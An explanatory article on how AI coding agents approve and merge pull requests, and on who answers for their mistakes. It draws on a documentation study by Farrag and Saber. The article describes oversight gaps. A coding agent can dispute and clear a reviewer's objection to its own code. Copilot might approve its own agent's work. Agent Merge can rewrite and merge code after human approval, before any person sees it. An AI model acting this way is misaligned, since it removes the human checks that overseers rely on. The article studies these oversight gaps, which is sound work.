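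Cursor also sells an agent that can do some of this evaluating. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent assigns reviewers and can approve low-risk pull requests. A user first chooses the approval criteria and the highest risk level the agent may approve. When somebody opens or updates a pull request, the agent can rate its risk, apply the project's policy files and consider the findings of Cursor's bug and security reviewers. It withholds approval if the risk is above the limit or those reviewers found something that needs a person's attention.

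Some of the safeguards are sensible. If a pull request loosens the approval policy, the agent doesn't apply the looser rules to that pull request. It waits about eight minutes for the other AI reviewers and doesn't approve if one of them is still working. But if a reviewer never started on the latest commit, the agent decides without it. Any member can edit the agent's settings on Team plans, but only administrators can on Enterprise plans.

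Suppose a developer sets the agent's risk limit for approving changes to "low" in March. In October, the agent approves a 12-line change to the leap-year rule, which it rates as low-risk because the change is short. The developer has never seen the code, but under the terms she, as the user, is still responsible for evaluating it.

These two facts are consistent, because a Cursor user can delegate the evaluation and still be responsible for it, just as a business owner who hires an accountant is still responsible for the tax return. Farrag and Saber accept this reading but object that the record can't show whether the user did what the terms require, since the agent's approval would look the same if she had read all 12 lines beforehand and left no comment.

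They also write that GitHub's record of the approval is the same whether a person or the agent judged the change. The kind of entry is the same, but the account name can differ. According to a reply in the support thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, Cursor's automations act as "cursor[bot]". Someone who sees that name knows that software gave the approval, but not whether a person also judged the change.

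Automatic merging of Dependabot updates also skips human review, but it follows a fixed rule, such as merging every minor update that passes the tests. Cursor's agent assesses the particular change and bases its approval on that assessment. Farrag and Saber consider this combination of assessment and approval new. A maintainer has to learn from experience which changes the agent classifies as low-risk.

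Greptile and cubic offer similar products. Greptile advises teams to start with low-risk changes and raise the limit only after they have seen enough automatic approvals to trust them. This is good advice as long as somebody checks whether those approvals were right. With cubic's *Auto approval*, the author of a pull request, or a bot such as a coding agent, can dispute a problem that cubic's reviewer found. The problem then stops blocking approval, so an agent could clear an objection to its own code, although cubic's other approval rules would still apply.

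### Copilot can't approve its own work

GitHub is stricter about Copilot. In the documentation that Farrag and Saber archived, Copilot's cloud agent can't approve or merge a pull request it wrote, and a person must do both. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the work doesn't count toward the required number, so somebody else has to approve. During the preview period, that developer couldn't approve the pull request at all under GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*.

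The rule guards against mistakes in the instructions, but only in projects that require approvals. In a project that doesn't, a developer working alone can still assign a task to Copilot and merge the result.

GitHub also stops automatic tests from running on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks a button. The tests may have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub tells users to inspect the code first, but they can click the button without doing so. Since March, administrators have been able to remove this step, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

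On September 1, about two weeks after Farrag and Saber collected their documents, GitHub introduced its own automatic approvals, which come from Copilot's separate review product and count toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators have to turn this on, and they can limit it to certain files. A new commit cancels the approval.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended the same review product to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's cloud agent. The September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot's approval can count as the required approval for a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, a developer who isn't allowed to give that approval for her agent's work could get it from another Copilot product, which would defeat much of the purpose of requiring a second reviewer. GitHub's *Application card* for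 its agents warns that Copilot's reviewer can miss problems and recommends careful human review in addition to Copilot's.

### Agent Merge

Copilot can also merge a pull request if a person tells it to. Users of the Copilot desktop app can do this by turning on Agent Merge. Copilot then reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it "as soon as GitHub allows", according to GitHub. A version that runs on GitHub's servers fixes failed tests and merge conflicts, and users can combine it with automatic merging.

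This doesn't necessarily break the rule against Copilot merging its own work, because a person gives the instruction and the project's requirements still apply. But the person may decide to merge before the final code exists. Suppose a colleague approves the leap-year fix at 4 p.m., and the developer turns on Agent Merge at 5 p.m. because a test is failing. Copilot rewrites part of the fix, the test passes, and Copilot merges the result at 2 a.m., before either person has seen the rewritten code.

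A project can prevent this by canceling approvals whenever someone adds a commit, or by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to change the code. Farrag and Saber believe both settings are off by default, though GitHub's documentation isn't explicit about this.

GitHub's terms don't describe any of these arrangements. The terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output before using it, but the section on AI doesn't mention agents. In three documents for GitHub's volume customers, Farrag and Saber found no express duty to check output. The duty may still exist in general law or in Microsoft terms that they didn't retrieve. Oddly, the customers most likely to run many agents have the less explicit instructions.

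### Whose name goes on the commit

Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. Claude Code adds a line crediting the model as co-author unless the developer turns it off. Devin commits code under its own bot account, but comments a user writes in its review tool appear under the user's name. Cursor signs its cloud agents' commits to confirm that they came from Cursor, but Farrag and Saber found no page explaining whether the agent or the person is the author.

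Two developers could therefore give the same instructions and get the same 12 lines, but one commit would list Copilot first and the other would list the developer first. Counting authors to measure how much code AI writes would give a different answer for each tool. GitHub says a search for a person's pull requests now includes those Copilot opened on their behalf, which reduces the problem for its own agent.

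The order of the names doesn't affect responsibility under the terms. Copilot's way is still more informative because it shows what wrote the code and who asked for it, and links to the session log so a later reader can see how the work went.

### Is the check compulsory, and does a person do it?

Farrag and Saber describe oversight by asking whether the software refuses to continue without a check and, separately, whether a person performs that check. They had started with a single scale, as people often do when they discuss whether a human is "in the loop" or "out of the loop", but replaced it because they couldn't find a place on it for Cursor's approving agent.

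| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | A required approval from a colleague, or the click before Copilot's tests run | Required tests, or Cursor's approval of low-risk changes |
| Optional | Reading the code because the documentation recommends it | Cursor's Bugbot or Devin Review, which report problems |

A colleague can give a required approval without reading the change, and an optional check can be thorough. Separating the questions mainly helps a team notice what it gives up when it replaces a colleague's required approval with Cursor's. The pull request page still shows that the project enforced its approval rule, but a person no longer has to look at the change.

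Claude Code's auto mode is one case that is hard to classify. If the agent tries to merge a pull request that no human has approved, a second AI model blocks it until a person manually allows the merge. Farrag and Saber count this as a check by a person, although a model triggers the check.

Of the 15 compulsory checks they classified, 13 are ones that users can turn on or off or may have permission to bypass. The companies' documentation states the default setting for only six of the 15. So a manager who reads that a tool supports required approvals can't assume that the team has them.

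### What the study leaves open

Because Farrag and Saber read documents and did not observe developers, they can show that Cursor offers automatic approvals, but not how many teams use them, how often the agent is wrong, or whether any investigation has failed for lack of a record. They also left out OpenAI's Codex, which wrote most of the pull requests in AIDev.

Claims that something is missing from the documentation need particular caution. The study made eight such claims. People who hadn't made them rechecked the pages, refuted five and found that a sixth needed qualifying. One of the overlooked pages described Claude Code's block on unapproved merges.

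The study's main finding, that no document describes a record of the user's own check, is also a claim of absence. It is better supported than the original eight were, because the researchers read the full sets of pages for it and the second author reread those from the four tools' makers. One overlooked page describing such a record would still refute it.

### Is anybody left without responsibility?

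In 2004, Matthias described a responsibility gap that arises when operators can't fully predict a machine's behavior. Holding the operator responsible for what the machine does may then be unfair, and the machine can't take responsibility either.

Cursor's approval of the leap-year change leaves a partial gap in responsibility. The developer could have predicted that the agent would misjudge some changes, though not those 12 lines, and she could have required a person's approval for any change to the date code. She can therefore answer for relying on the agent, even if there may be nobody to blame for this mistake. Copilot's usual process leaves less of a gap, because a second person can catch the mistake before the merge.

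A different worry is that the wrong person will get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over a system absorbs the blame for what it did, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Copilot's commits name a developer as co-author of code that Copilot wrote. In most cases she has a lot of control over that code, because she chose the task, can read the code and can refuse to merge it. The credit may seem to blame her for something she had little control over, but that criticism is usually unfair to GitHub. She would have much less control if her employer expected her to merge 40 of these changes a day and disciplined her when one failed.

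On Cursor's Team plans, one member could raise the risk limit for the agent's approvals, and a colleague whose pull request it then approved could get the blame for a bug. The terms don't settle which member is at fault, because the "user" they hold responsible is normally the whole company, as Farrag and Saber point out.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that when agents produce changes faster than people can check them, the people with the authority to approve changes no longer understand what they are approving. They call the result ritual review. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews and needs 20 minutes to review a pull request carefully. She can handle 18 a day. If agents open 45 and she has to get through them all, she has eight minutes for each and will approve many without understanding them.

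GitHub's rule about a second reviewer doesn't prevent careless approval. The second developer didn't give Copilot its instructions, may know little about the task and has her own work to do. If she approves a change without reading it, the project meets the requirement but gains almost nothing. Cursor's product is arguably less misleading in that situation, because a bot's approval doesn't suggest that a person read the code. It could also give her more time for risky changes, if the agent is good at identifying them.

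Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on how common ritual review is. They think better models and tests can delay the problem but can't restore individual responsibility once there are too many changes to review. An organization must then limit the number of changes, assign responsibility at a higher level, or let the system act on its own and accept liability for the results. DataFusion's limit of three open pull requests is a modest version of the first option. A team can keep individual reviewers responsible if it limits changes to what they can read.

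### The case that somebody is already answerable

A company that turns on automatic approval chooses the risk limit, benefits from faster releases and can turn the feature off again. If the leap-year bug overcharges customers, they can demand refunds from the company without knowing who read which line of code. Companies already answer for their employees' mistakes, which they can't fully predict either. On this view, whoever sets up an agent and profits from it is answerable for what it does, so there is no gap in accountability.

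A better record might not help much either. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the argument that reading code leaves no natural trace. If GitHub made every approver tick a box saying "I have read this change", people would soon tick it as automatically as they now click "approve".

This is a good answer for customers, who mostly need somebody to put things right. Bovens also allows for holding an organization to account as a whole. People within the company still need to know whether the limit was too high, the policy was unclear or a reviewer was careless, because each problem needs a different fix. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to competent people, but it doesn't class coding agents as high-risk.

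The argument also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the customer and the seller. The customer configures Cursor's agent, but Cursor profits from it too, and Cursor's default criteria apply if the customer hasn't written any. Cursor nevertheless limits its total liability to six months of the customer's fees or $100, whichever is greater. A volunteer project may have no company that profits from it, and users who lose money because of a bug usually have nobody to ask for a refund.

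Teams can make it easier to find out who is behind an approval rule. Cursor's agent follows the criteria in APPROVAL_POLICY.md, a file in the repository. If a team writes its rules there, Git records a name with each change to them. If, for example, the agent approves a bad change to date code in October, the team can see who decided in March that such code didn't need a human reviewer, and ask them why.
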